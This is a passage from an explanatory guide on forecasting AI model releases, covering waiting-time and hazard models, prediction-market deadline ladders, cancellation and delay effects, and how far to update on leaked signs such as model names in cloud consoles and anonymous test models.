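The exponential model is clearly wrong for the first 30 days after a record. The gamma and Weibull models differ little until about 90 days, beyond which there is almost no data to choose between them. The 60-day figure is uncertain because only four earlier gaps lasted that long, and two of those lasted more than 90 days. But it does not depend much on the exact inputs. A mean of 51 days and a standard deviation of 26 days would give 74%.

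GPT-6 Astra ended the gap after 86 days (84 if Claude Fable 5.1 counts as a record). Either way, a record came before the 30 days ended on 7 September, and the gamma model's 77% was the better forecast.

The exponential did better on a different question about the same gap. On 9 June, when Fable 5 came out, the gamma model gave an 89% chance of another record by 31 August and the exponential gave 80%, but no record came by then. The gamma model gave a 9% chance of a gap of 86 days or more, against 19% for the exponential. One gap can't show which model is better, and here the model that looks better depends on the forecast date.

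The 16 gaps leave out the 352 days that GPT-4 led the index. Suppose that one gap in 17 is a long one, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 352 days, and that the rest follow the gamma. After 60 days without a record, the chance that the current gap is a long one rises from 6% to 14%, because long gaps are much more likely to last 60 days. The probability of a record in the next 30 days is then 67%, compared with 77% under the gamma alone, and 67% seems the fairer forecast for 8 August.

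### Renewal processes

A renewal process is a series of events whose gaps are independent draws from one distribution, so the clock restarts after every event. Engineers developed the theory for machine parts that were replaced when they failed. The Poisson process is the special case with exponential gaps. Croston's original model for spare-parts demand is the equivalent of the Poisson process when time is counted in whole periods.

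The theory also handles questions about several events. The sum of two independent gamma waits with the same scale is a gamma wait with double the shape. For the 90 days after a record, the two models give:

| New records within 90 days | At least one | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson process | 82% | 52% |
| Renewal process with gamma gaps | 93% | 37% |

Over long periods the variance-to-mean ratio of the count approaches (σ/μ)², which is 0.21 for the records. In a year with seven expected records, the standard deviation is then about 1.2 records, compared with 2.6 for a Poisson process. A Poisson model therefore gives ranges that are too wide for regular events, whereas its ranges for lumpy counts are usually too narrow.

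Türkmen and colleagues tested whether flexible gaps improve forecasts of demand. On simulated orders that came exactly every 20 hours, the constant-hazard model forecast a flat rate, while the model with flexible gaps reproduced the cycle. On real data, the results were mixed. Flexible gaps cut the error of the median forecast by 12% for US car parts, which had demand in about 13 months per series, but raised that error by 26% for Walmart products, which had about 600 selling days per series. Averaged over five data sets, models with flexible gaps did about 4% better on the median forecast and 5% worse on the 90th percentile. Forecasters should therefore check that past gaps are regular before giving up the exponential model.

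The assumption of independent gaps is doubtful for AI records, because three of the four longest gaps came in a row. A forecaster can let the mean follow a smoothed average of recent gaps, but Türkmen and colleagues found that this brought little or no improvement on average. If a dozen companies each release models at steady intervals but independently of one another, their combined releases are less regular and come close to a Poisson process. The exponential model is therefore reasonable for a release by any company, while the gamma suits one company's flagships better.

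### Events with little or no history

Suppose a laboratory has never published the weights of a model (the numbers that a user needs to run it independently). There are no gaps to average, and a base rate of zero would mean that the event cannot happen. Laplace's rule of succession avoids the zero. It assumes that, before any evidence, every value of the unknown probability is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is

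(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After n trials with no successes, the chance of at least one in the next m trials is m / (n + m + 1).

For a laboratory that has gone three years without publishing weights, the chance that it will do so in the next year is 1/5, or 20%, if a trial is a year. With monthly trials it is 12/49, or 24%. The time-based version removes this arbitrary choice by shrinking the trials until they have no length. If the event has not happened in time T, the probability that it happens within a further time d is

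d / (T + d)

which gives 25% for the laboratory. With s past events in time T, the probability becomes

1 − (T / (T + d))^(s+1)

For the records, T is 891 days on 8 August, s is 16 and d is 30, so the formula gives 43%. The exponential model gives almost the same result, 44%, so the rule matters only when the history is short.

The rule's main weakness is that T depends on when the forecaster starts counting. If the laboratory is six years old but released its first model three years ago, T could be three or six years, which gives 25% or 14%. The rule also gives absurd results for short histories. An event that nobody thought of until last week would have a 50% chance of happening by next week. Ten names first suggested last week for Google's next model would each have a 50% chance of being used by next week, although only one can be.

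A comparison group can improve this estimate. If similar laboratories have published weights about once per ten laboratory-years, the forecaster can add those ten years to the three, which gives a probability of 1 / (13 + 1), or 7%, for the next year. This is much lower than 25%, and it depends mostly on the choice of comparison group.

The rule also implies that the hazard falls as the wait grows, because each month without the event is evidence that the rate is low. That makes sense for an event nobody is known to be preparing. For a model that a company is testing, a rising hazard is usually more plausible.

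### Reading a hazard from a deadline ladder

A deadline ladder lets a forecaster work in the other direction, from market probabilities to the hazard that traders imply. On 17 June 2026, Kalshi's traders were pricing contracts on when the 7-day average of ships through the Strait of Hormuz would pass 60. The price of each contract gives one minus S(t), if prices are taken at face value. Between two deadlines a and b that are n days apart, the average daily hazard is

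ln(S(a) / S(b)) / n

| Deadline | 1 Jul | 15 Jul | 1 Aug | 1 Sep | 1 Nov | 1 Jan | 1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 14% | 32% | 50% | 62% | 76% | 82% | 86% |
| Days since previous deadline | 14 | 14 | 17 | 31 | 61 | 61 | 90 |
| Chance in the interval, if not before | 14% | 21% | 26% | 24% | 37% | 25% | 22% |
| Hazard per day | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The hazard starts at 1.1% a day, peaks at 1.8% in late July and then falls to 0.3%. It starts low because a rolling average lags. Even if traffic had returned to 90 ships a day overnight, the average would have taken five days to pass 60. The peak reflects hopes for a quick reopening. FutureSearch noted a framework for an interim deal between the United States and Iran, and about 25 commercial ships crossed on 18 June.

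Traders were unsure whether the deal would hold, and the later fall doesn't mean they expected conditions to get worse. If the deal held, ships would probably return within weeks, so if the strait was still quiet in November, the deal had probably failed. The low winter hazard applies to that case.

The ladder also shows how to update as deadlines pass. On 17 June the chance of passing 60 by 1 September was 62%. For someone who knew on 1 August only that it had not happened yet, the chance was 24% (1 − 0.38/0.50).

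The probabilities in such a ladder must never fall as the deadline gets later, because an event that happens by 15 July has also happened by 1 August. Suppose the contract for 15 July cost 32 cents and the one for 1 August cost 30. A trader could buy "yes" for 1 August at 30 cents and "no" for 15 July at 68. The pair would cost 98 cents and pay $1, or $2 if the event happened between the two dates.

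Forecasters who estimate each deadline separately often break this rule. Kumar, Daliri and Gupta (2026), in *From Detection to Anticipation*, trained a model to predict whether a speaker would stutter within several time limits, from 0.3 to 1.5 seconds. When the model estimated each limit independently, it gave a longer limit a lower probability than a shorter one at 68.9% of the moments tested. Estimating a hazard for each tenth of a second and multiplying the chances of no stutter made this error impossible, and the model predicted almost as well. A forecaster can do the same for a release question by setting a hazard for each week and calculating the probability for every deadline from those hazards.

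Monotonicity holds only if the contracts' rules are identical apart from the date. It doesn't apply to contracts on the average's value on a stated day, because an average can rise and fall again.

The Hormuz average did not pass 60 that summer. In Hamamoto's copy of the data, all of July had fewer ships than a single week would have needed. Orrery's *Strait of Hormuz traffic returns to normal by...?* shows Polymarket's similar contract for 31 August at 2 cents shortly before the deadline. Hostilities had resumed in early July, according to Gulf News' *Hormuz shipping 'below normal, but not stalled'*, and in early November a British monitoring service counted 325 crossings in a week, or 46 a day. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports that US naval data showed about 32 US-assisted crossings a day late that month. These sources count different ships from PortWatch,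 but none suggests that the average reached 60 in the autumn.

The traders' 62% for 1 September was therefore on the wrong side of 50%. The missed deadlines all had the same cause, so they count as one bad forecast, not several. A ladder also reflects only what traders know on its date, so the hazards from 17 June were out of date once fighting resumed.

### When the event may never happen

The exponential, gamma and Weibull models all assume that the event will happen eventually. If there is a probability ν (nu) that it never will, the survival function becomes

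S(t) = ν + (1 − ν) × S₁(t)

where S₁ is the survival function for the case in which the event does happen. The probability of the event in the next d days, after w days of waiting, is

(1 − ν) × (S₁(w) − S₁(w + d)) / (ν + (1 − ν) × S₁(w))

and the never-happens share has by then grown to

ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × S₁(w))

This model closely reproduces the Hormuz ladder. With ν at 13% and a constant hazard of 1.6% a day otherwise, the probabilities for the seven deadlines are 17%, 31%, 45%, 61%, 77%, 83% and 86%. The falling hazard in the market prices can therefore be explained without any change in the strait over time. "Never" here means not until well after April 2027, since we can't tell a very long wait from a permanent one using these prices.

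An announced AI model may never be released. Pichai said in May 2026 that Google would release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. According to 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), the model appeared for about 30 minutes in July on Arena, a site where users compare models. On 11 August, the same article relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google might have shelved the model. Google confirmed on 30 September that it no longer planned to release it, according to The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*.

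Suppose that on 1 June a forecaster gave a 10% chance that Google would never release the model, and otherwise expected an exponential wait averaging 30 days. With no news except the lack of a release, the probabilities would have moved as follows:

| Date | 1 June | 1 July | 11 August | 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never released | 10% | 23% | 54% | 86% |
| Released in the next 30 days | 57% | 49% | 29% | 9% |

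The table shows that a missed target date makes an imminent release less likely, because a long silence after a promised date is hard to explain unless something has gone wrong. Traders were still hopeful in the summer. SailGP's *Best AI Prediction Market Sites of 2026*, a weak source that advertises trading sites, shows a Kalshi contract on Gemini 3.5 Pro at 50 cents for "yes" and 56 cents for "no", which implies a probability between 44% and 50%. The page gives the same prices for two deadlines, 1 August and 16 August. Both could be right only if traders saw no chance of a release between those dates.

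The 10% is a guess, and past cases give only a rough check on it. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 44 proprietary models in 2026 up to 18 November. At least two planned flagships, Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-6.1 Astra, did not come out. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved Astra's October release after internal safety tests. That makes two unreleased models out of 46, or about 4%. But most of the 44 were not flagships that a company had promised in public, so the unreleased share should be higher for models like Gemini 3.5 Pro.

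### A named product or any new flagship

Cancellation competes with release, since whichever comes first rules out the other. If the hazard of release is r a day and the hazard of cancellation is c, the probability of a release by day t is

r / (r + c) × (1 − e^(−(r + c)t))

With a release rate r of 2% per day and a cancellation rate c of 0.5% per day, the chance of release is 42% within 30 days and 76% within 120 days. Ignoring cancellation would give 45% and 91%, so the error grows from 3 percentage points at 30 days to 15 at 120 days.

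Cancellation affects a question about "any new flagship" much less than one about a named model, because the release hazards of all the candidates add up and cancelling one may speed up another. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* describes how Google dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro to focus on Gemini 4. For a deadline of 30 November, the questions on Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-6.1 Astra resolve "no", but questions on any new flagship from Google or OpenAI resolve "yes" because Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in time.

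The choice of statistical model should depend on the wording of the forecasting question. If the question is about any new flagship, the forecaster can use the time since the company's last one, and a long wait usually raises the hazard. If it is about a named product, the forecaster needs to include a probability that the product is never released, which rises with a long wait after the promised date.

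### Delays by decision

A company can also postpone a model on purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 30 November 2026 that the company had moved pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a delay of at least six weeks, which Anthropic would extend if its progress on safety and security fell short.

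A delay of δ days shifts the survival curve to the right, so S(t) becomes S(t − δ). If the length of the delay is uncertain, the forecaster averages the shifted curves, weighting each by its probability. As an invented example, suppose that without a delay, the release date of Anthropic's next model follows a bell curve with a mean 240 days after 30 November and a standard deviation of 60 days. The chance of a release by 31 July 2027 is then 52%. It falls to 26% with a delay of 42 days and 7% with a delay of 90 days. If the shorter delay has a 70% chance and the longer one 30%, the average is 20%. A six-week delay can therefore halve the probability of a release by a deadline near the middle of the distribution.

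The delay has no direct effect on models that have already finished pretraining. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced the delay. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily news list, lists that launch under 30 November, so a forecaster who treated its dates as release dates would start counting three weeks late.

Some pauses stop releases directly. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models before Amodei's announcement, according to The Straits Times. While such a pause lasts, the hazard for general availability is close to zero, and the forecast depends mostly on when the company will lift it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, the Associated Press reported, but still released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, so a forecast that pushed every OpenAI release into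 2027 because of the pause would have been wrong.

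## Signs that a release is coming and how far to move on them

The waiting-time models above use the dates of past releases. A forecaster often also has evidence about a particular model, such as its name on a company's servers or a remark by an executive. These leading indicators differ in how long before the release they appear (their lead time) and in how often they are false alarms.

### What forecasters watch

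A company has to load a model onto its servers before customers can use it, and the model's name sometimes becomes visible before the release. On 5 November 2025, TestingCatalog's *Google plans to release Gemini 3 Pro preview in November* (2025) reported the identifier "gemini-3-pro-preview-11-2025" on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI developers. On 12 November, TestingCatalog's *Gemini 3 spotted again as Google readies its release* (2025) reported a mention in a new build of the Gemini iPhone app. Google launched the model on 18 November, according to *What's New in Gemini 3.0* by Osmani (2025), who worked on the release as a director at Google Cloud. That was 13 days after the first report and 6 days after the second. TestingCatalog identified the right model but wrongly inferred from the label that only select users would get it in November, with a broad release in December.

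The same kind of sign failed three months later. Çıtak (2026) reported on 4 February that developers had found "claude-sonnet-5@20260203" in a Vertex AI log. They took the last eight digits to mean a launch on 3 February. On 15 May, 101 days after 3 February, the AI consulting agency Digital Applied still listed Claude Sonnet 5 as a future release in its *Frontier Model Q3 2026 Release Forecast* (2026). The date in an identifier need not be a launch date. Anthropic's identifier for Claude Opus 4.5 ends in 20251101, but the company released that model on 24 November 2025, according to Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026).

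Companies also test unreleased models in public under invented names. On 20 August 2026, Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The Chinese company Z.ai confirmed on 26 August that the model was its own, according to Politis' *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha*. Users had also suspected Microsoft, Google, Xiaomi and DeepSeek.

Guesses about who made an anonymous model are often wrong. When Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, many developers took it for DeepSeek V4. TVN24's *Potężny model wywołał poruszenie. Zagadka dla branży*, based on a Reuters report, quotes an engineer who considered its style of reasoning the strongest clue and an analyst who thought it probably wasn't DeepSeek's. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* reports that some users cited its May 2025 knowledge cutoff, which matched early reports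 about V4, while one thought the model was far too weak to be V4. Xiaomi had made it, as 凤凰网's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026) reports. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April, 44 days after Hunter Alpha appeared.

Retirement notices for older models usually come too late to help forecast the release of their replacements. TecAdmin lists 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as its replacement, but Anthropic had already released Sonnet 5.5 in September. OpenAI told users of GPT-5, which is due to shut down on 11 December, to move to models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, although GPT-6.2 Sol was already available. A notice would be a leading indicator only if it listed a replacement that had not yet been released.

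Executives' statements come earlier but are less reliable. Pichai mentioned Gemini 4 in late July, 66 days before Google announced Argon. He had earlier said that Google would release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but Google cancelled the release.

Press reports based on inside information can predict whether a model will be released. In March 2026, Chinese media reported that DeepSeek might present V4 in April, and it did. A SemiAnalysis report that Google might have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro was circulating by 11 August, 50 days before Google confirmed it.

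Safety testing is another sign that a release is coming. The Business Times reported that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models when it announced Argon. Paying customers got the model 13 days later. Google's full safety report was not an early sign because it came out with the wide release, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter.

| Sign | Example | What followed | Lead time |
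|---|---|---|---|
| Name in a cloud console | Gemini 3 Pro, 5 Nov 2025 | Release on 18 Nov | 13 days |
| Name in an app | Gemini 3 Pro, 12 Nov 2025 | Release on 18 Nov | 6 days |
| Name in a server log | Claude Sonnet 5, early Feb 2026 | No release by 15 May | False alarm |
| Anonymous model | Ox Alpha, 20 Aug 2026 | Z.ai confirmed it on 26 Aug | 6 days |
| Retirement notice | Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 30 Nov 2026 | Replacement already on sale | Negative |
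| Executive's statement | Pichai on Gemini 4, late Jul 2026 | Announcement on 30 Sep | 66 days |
| Press report | DeepSeek V4, Mar 2026 | Preview on 24 Apr | About a month |
| Government testing | Gemini 4 Argon, 30 Sep 2026 | Paid access on 13 Oct | 13 days |

The agency Digital Applied estimates that OpenAI typically announces extra API capacity two to four weeks before a flagship release, and that release notes for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, typically contain hints of a new Opus model two or three weeks ahead. DeepSeek creates a public page for a model's files only hours or days before launch. Digital Applied doesn't estimate how often these signs appear without a release, so its readers can't tell how far to adjust a forecast when they see one.

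### The update rule

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a company will release a certain model in the next 14 days. The model's name then turns up in a cloud console. Two rates determine how much this should change the forecast. The hit rate is the probability of seeing the sign if the release is going to happen within the 14 days, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of seeing it if the release is not. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives

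new odds = prior odds × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 6. The prior odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 3 to 7, so the new odds are 18 to 7. The probability is 18/25, or 72%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such situations, 30 lead to a release, and the sign is visible in 18 of them. The sign is also visible in 7 of the 70 that don't. So a forecaster who sees the sign is in one of 25 situations, and 18 of those lead to a release.

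The absence of a sign is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.9, which lowers the probability from 30% to 16%. A forecaster who raises the estimate after every leak but never lowers it in quiet periods will overestimate the probability on average.

The table keeps the hit rate at 0.6 and varies the other two inputs:

| False-alarm rate | Prior of 5% | Prior of 30% | Prior of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
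| 0.02 | 61% | 93% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 72% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 46% | 75% |

If a release is very unlikely to begin with, it remains unlikely even after a good sign appears. A sign's false-alarm rate also tends to matter more than its hit rate. If the probability of a release is 30% beforehand, a sign with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 raises it to 72%. Increasing the hit rate to 0.9 would make that 79%, while halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05 would make it 84%.

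The appearance of an anonymous model can have a high false-alarm rate as a sign of a release. Ox Alpha was the fifth anonymous model on OpenRouter in about six months, according to International Business Times' *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access*. Excluding Ox Alpha, because its arrival prompted the count, four in six months implies a 26% chance of a new one in any 14 days. If the sign is merely "an anonymous model has appeared", its false-alarm rate for any one company is therefore about 0.26. Even if the company tested every model this way, the likelihood ratio would be at most 3.8, which would raise a prior of 30% to at most 62%.

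The sign is more useful when there is evidence of who made the model. One analysis found that Ox Alpha's tokenizer, the component that splits text into units, matched that of Z.ai's GLM models in all 30 tests. Developers also traced an error message to Z.ai's systems. Both clues would be much less likely if another company had made the model.

Hit rates and false-alarm rates also depend on the length of the forecast, so the forecaster needs both for the period in the question. A name that usually appears 13 days before launch barely changes the probability of a launch in the next three days, and a remark that comes 66 days ahead may even lower the probability for the next two weeks.

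### Two signs from one leak

The Sonnet 5 log entry produced a lot of apparent evidence. Within 48 hours there were claims about benchmark scores, speculation about prices and a codename, "Fennec", according to Intelligibberish's *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Spotted in Vertex AI Logs* (2026). Verdent's log of sightings has three entries for 2 and 3 February: the leak, a developer's post citing a score of 82.1% on a programming test, and a news article on the expected wave of releases.

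A forecaster who treated the leak and one of these reports as independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, would multiply the odds by 36, raising a 30% prior to 94%. If the report only repeats the leak, the probability should stay at the 72% implied by the leak alone.

The correct ratio for a second sign takes the first as given:

P(second sign | release, first sign) / P(second sign | no release, first sign)

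If journalists write up every leak, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1. If they write up 95% of the leaks that precede a release and 80% of the others, the ratio is 1.19 and the forecast rises from 72% to 75%.

Signs from separate systems deserve more weight. The Vertex AI entry and the iPhone app both mentioned Gemini 3 Pro, and neither mention caused the other. They were still not independent, because a company preparing a launch for next month may leave traces in both places this month. Suppose the second sign still has a hit rate of 0.6, but a false-alarm rate of 0.3 once the first has appeared. The ratio is then 2, and the forecast rises from 72% to 84%, rather than to the 94% it would reach if the signs were independent. Techzine (2025) described the Vertex AI reference along with others in AI Studio, another Google tool for developers, so a reader should count the references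 rather than treat the article as one sign.

Before multiplying, a forecaster should trace each report to the screenshot, log or person it came from and count those sources. The search behind the Sonnet 5 leak also turned up a second unreleased model, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The leak was a false alarm about Sonnet 5, but a forecaster who took it as a sign that some new Claude model was coming would have been right.

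### Signs in a hazard model

Bayes' rule gives a probability for one period. To answer questions with several deadlines, a forecaster can put the sign into a hazard model as a covariate, which is a variable that raises or lowers the hazard:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(γx(t))

h₀(t) is the hazard without the sign, and x(t) is 1 while the sign is current and 0 otherwise. A current sign multiplies the hazard by e^γ. h₀(t) can be constant or rise with the time since the last release, as in the gamma model.

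In the example, the probability of a release within 14 days is 72% with the sign and 16% without it. With constant hazards, these correspond to 9.1% and 1.2% per day, so e^γ is about 7.3. If the sign stays relevant for 14 days and the hazard then returns to its baseline, the probabilities are:

| Days from now | 7 | 14 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign seen today | 47% | 72% | 77% | 84% |
| No sign now or later | 8% | 16% | 31% | 53% |

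A forecaster who sees no sign today has to average over the dates when one might appear, instead of using the second row as the forecast, because a sign may appear next week. If day 14 passes without a release, the forecaster should also raise the probability that the company has dropped the model, as after a missed target date.

A covariate can enter a model in which launches trigger launches. *Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology* (2026) does this for the fungus that causes apple scab, which releases spores in bursts. The event rate is

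λ(t) = e^(μ + γ₁x₁(t) + … + γₚxₚ(t)) + Σ ρβ × e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

The first term depends on p weather variables, such as humidity and leaf wetness. The second is the self-exciting term described above, with ρ as the branching ratio. For AI releases, the first term could include leaks and the arrival of new chips, and the second would measure how much launches trigger other launches. Such a model can distinguish launches that share a cause from launches that trigger one another, but only if the forecaster has measured the shared cause.

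A model with many variables will fit noise when there are few events. The apple-scab model guards against this by assuming that each variable has either almost no effect or a real one, and estimating the probability of each. A variable has almost no effect if changing it by one standard deviation changes the baseline rate by at most about 10%. A real effect can plausibly multiply the rate by anything from 0.14 to 7.1.

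A forecaster with a single sign can estimate its multiplier by comparing the daily release rates with and without the sign. Suppose 8 releases happened over 160 days with a current sign, and 6 happened over 400 days without one. The rates are 5% and 1.5% a day, so the multiplier is 3.3. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/8 + 1/6), or 0.54, which gives an 80% range of 1.7 to 6.7. With only 14 releases, the forecaster can conclude that the sign probably helps but can't estimate precisely how much.

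### Why the rates are hard to know

People remember leaks that were followed by a release, and news sites link back to them, but rumours that come to nothing are rarely reported on afterwards. This makes the false-alarm rate look lower than it is. It barely affects the hit rate, because a forecaster can go through the list of releases and look for earlier leaks. If signs are present in 30% of the periods without a release but the forecaster remembers only a third of those cases, the false-alarm rate looks like 10%. The forecaster then puts the probability of a release at 72% when it should be 46%.

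Searching for leaks after a release also inflates the hit rate a little, because anyone who knows a model's name can find traces that meant nothing to people at the time. Unclear claims cause a similar problem. Union Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 16 September 2026. AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* reports that it reminded one user of GPT, while others believed it belonged to the GLM family. With such different guesses, someone could later claim to have known who made it.

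How reliably a sign predicts a release changes as companies learn what outsiders watch. 凤凰网's article argues that releasing models anonymously has become a form of marketing, particularly for Chinese companies that want developers abroad to try their models. If more companies do this, anonymous models will be weaker evidence about the launch of any particular flagship.

A log fixes most of these problems if the forecaster fills it in before knowing the outcome. Each entry needs:

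- the date and time when the forecaster first saw the sign, with a saved copy
- the original source, so that later reports of the same leak go under the same entry
- the event it points to, in words that a question's rules could settle
- a deadline, such as 14 days
- the probability before and after the sign
- the outcome on the deadline, including "nothing happened"

A forecaster would have logged Hunter Alpha on 11 March as a sign that DeepSeek V4 would be released by 25 March, and would later have closed the entry as a false alarm. Union Alpha would need two entries, one for OpenAI and one for Z.ai, and at least one would have to turn out wrong. Verdent's log has dates, sources and confidence levels but no deadlines, so a claim in it could stay open indefinitely.

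The log also has to cover times without signs. The simplest way is to check the same list of places on a fixed day every two weeks and record whether each sign is present. Suppose one sign was present in 6 of the 10 periods that ended in a release and in 3 of the 30 that didn't. Applying Laplace's rule to both rates gives 7/12 and 4/32, a likelihood ratio of 4.7, which raises a prior of 30% to 67%. The rule also prevents an early run of successes from pushing a forecast to 100%.

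Epidemiologists built a large version of such a log. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart et al., 2021) describes a database with an "as of" feature that retrieves the figures as they stood on an earlier date. A forecaster can do the same by saving copies of web pages, since the pages may be revised after a launch.

### How indicators have done in other fields

Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon University group that built this database, used it to test whether early signs improve COVID-19 forecasts. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) forecast the 7-day average of new cases in 306 US regions, 7 to 21 days ahead, from June to December 2020. Their basic model used only the current average and those from one and two weeks earlier. They then added five indicators, one at a time: three from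 insurance claims for doctor visits, one from a survey that asked people whether they knew anyone ill nearby, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste.

Each indicator improved accuracy overall, but McDonald and colleagues call the gains "modest". The best models beat a forecast of no change by about 20% at the shorter horizons and by about 10% at three weeks. Some of that improvement came from past cases alone, and the indicators added the rest. Replacing the indicators with random noise removed the gain they had added, which suggests that they carried information.

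The indicators helped most when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising, which is when a warning would be most valuable, some of the insurance indicators made forecasts worse, and only the Google searches helped on average. This is a reason to test signs of AI releases separately in the periods that matter, such as the weeks before a flagship release, as well as over a whole year.

McDonald and colleagues also found that using final insurance claims figures, instead of those available on the day, made the models look up to 10% better than they were. Claims arrive late and keep changing for weeks. One insurance indicator performed about as well as the best models with final data but gave almost no improvement in case forecasts in real time. A forecaster who studies old leaks with today's search engine makes the same mistake, because the results can include information that wasn't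 available at the time.

Every daily model in this study learned from 6,426 observations, and the researchers could score hundreds of regions. No forecaster of AI releases has those advantages. But an AI model's name on a company's own server is more closely tied to a launch than a Google search is to a positive test, so it may well improve forecasts by more than the gains in this study, though the improvement would be far harder to measure.

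Leading indicators have a longer history in economics, where one recently gave a false signal. The Conference Board, a business research group, combines ten series into its Leading Economic Index, which usually turns about seven months before the economy does. The index fell for 23 months in a row, from March 2022 to January 2024, and had signalled a recession since the summer of 2022, according to Reuters' *Leading Economic Index no longer signals US recession* (2024), but no recession followed. On 20 February 2024, The Conference Board (2024) announced that the index no longer signalled one, because six of its ten components had improved over the previous six months.

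Only two earlier declines in the leading index had lasted longer, and the economy went into recession both times, in 1973–75 and 2007–09, according to MarketWatch's *Leading index for U.S. economy posts first increase in two years* (2024). From those two cases, Laplace's rule would have given a 75% chance of recession with the next such decline. With the latest decline included as a false alarm, the rule gives 60%.

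The index's ten components are not independent signs. Four of them measure hours or orders in manufacturing, so a factory slump can pull all four down while the rest of the economy grows. MarketWatch notes that the economy departed from its normal patterns after the pandemic. AI companies change their habits much faster than the economy does. For example, Google replaced its "Pro" and "Flash" names with Argon, Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen, so anyone who searched its software for "Gemini 4 Pro" was looking for a product that was never released.

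### Grading a forecast from May 2026

Digital Applied's forecast of 15 May is a good one to grade because it gave each of five models a 70% launch window and a probability of launching in roughly that period. It covered the third quarter and drew on each company's past release pace, public signs, chip supply and the idea that companies avoid launching in the same week.

| Model | 70% window | Probability | Outcome |
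|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 18 Aug–12 Sep | 78% | GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8–30 Sep | 72% | Out by 24 Jul |
| Gemini 4 | 14 Jul–8 Aug | 70% | Announced 30 Sep, paid access 13 Oct |
| DeepSeek V5 | 1–30 Sep | 65% | Not released by 30 Sep |
| Grok 5 | 11 Aug–15 Sep | 55% | Not released by 30 Sep |

The date used for Opus 5 is when the ARC Prize Foundation published its post *Claude Opus 5*, which gave the model's test scores. The post appeared 46 days before the 70% window opened and 32 days before the agency's wider 90% window opened. DeepSeek was still on version 4.1 in late September, and Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4.6 in August instead of Grok 5.

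One of the five launches fell inside its window, whereas well-calibrated 70% windows would contain 3.5 on average. If the five outcomes were independent, the chance of one or none would be 3%. The five probabilities have a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every model 50%. Five launches are a small sample, but the errors went in both directions, so moving all the windows later would not have fixed them.

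Some of the numbers also contradict each other. DeepSeek V5 had a 70% window covering exactly September but a 65% probability of launching that month. Grok 5 had a 70% window entirely within August and September but a 55% probability of launching in those two months. The figures are consistent only if the windows assume that the model is released, and the forecast doesn't include this condition. It would have been better to give each model an explicit probability of no release in the quarter.

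The assumption that companies avoid launching at the same time also failed, since four of them launched models in the first three days of September. The forecast's five candidates also left out Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released 25 days later and which immediately topped Epoch's index. A list of named products can miss a model whose name isn't public, but a forecast for "any new Anthropic flagship" would have included Claude Fable 5.

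For Gemini 4, a remark by Pichai in late July could have corrected the error. He spoke of where the frontier would be "when Gemini 4 comes out", a strange way to describe a product due within two weeks. A forecaster using Digital Applied's 70% should have sharply cut the chance of a launch by 8 August and moved most of that probability into the autumn.

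## Prediction-market prices as a leading indicator

Digital Applied published its probabilities once, in May. A market price changes whenever someone trades, so it can reflect a leak or a delay within minutes.

A price of 30 cents on a $1 contract implies a 30% chance of release because traders buy when they think the chance is higher and sell when they think it is lower. A trader who puts the chance at 40%, for example, expects to gain 10 cents per contract by buying. The price settles where buying and selling balance. The highest bid and the lowest offer usually differ, and the normal estimate is their midpoint.

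Prices for competing outcomes don't always add up to 100%. On 24 March 2026, PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026) listed Polymarket's prices for which company would have the best model at the end of June: 56.7% for Anthropic, 28% for OpenAI, 26.5% for Google and 5.2% for xAI, a total of 116%. The simplest correction is to divide each price by the total, which lowers Anthropic's to 49%.

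### What bends a price

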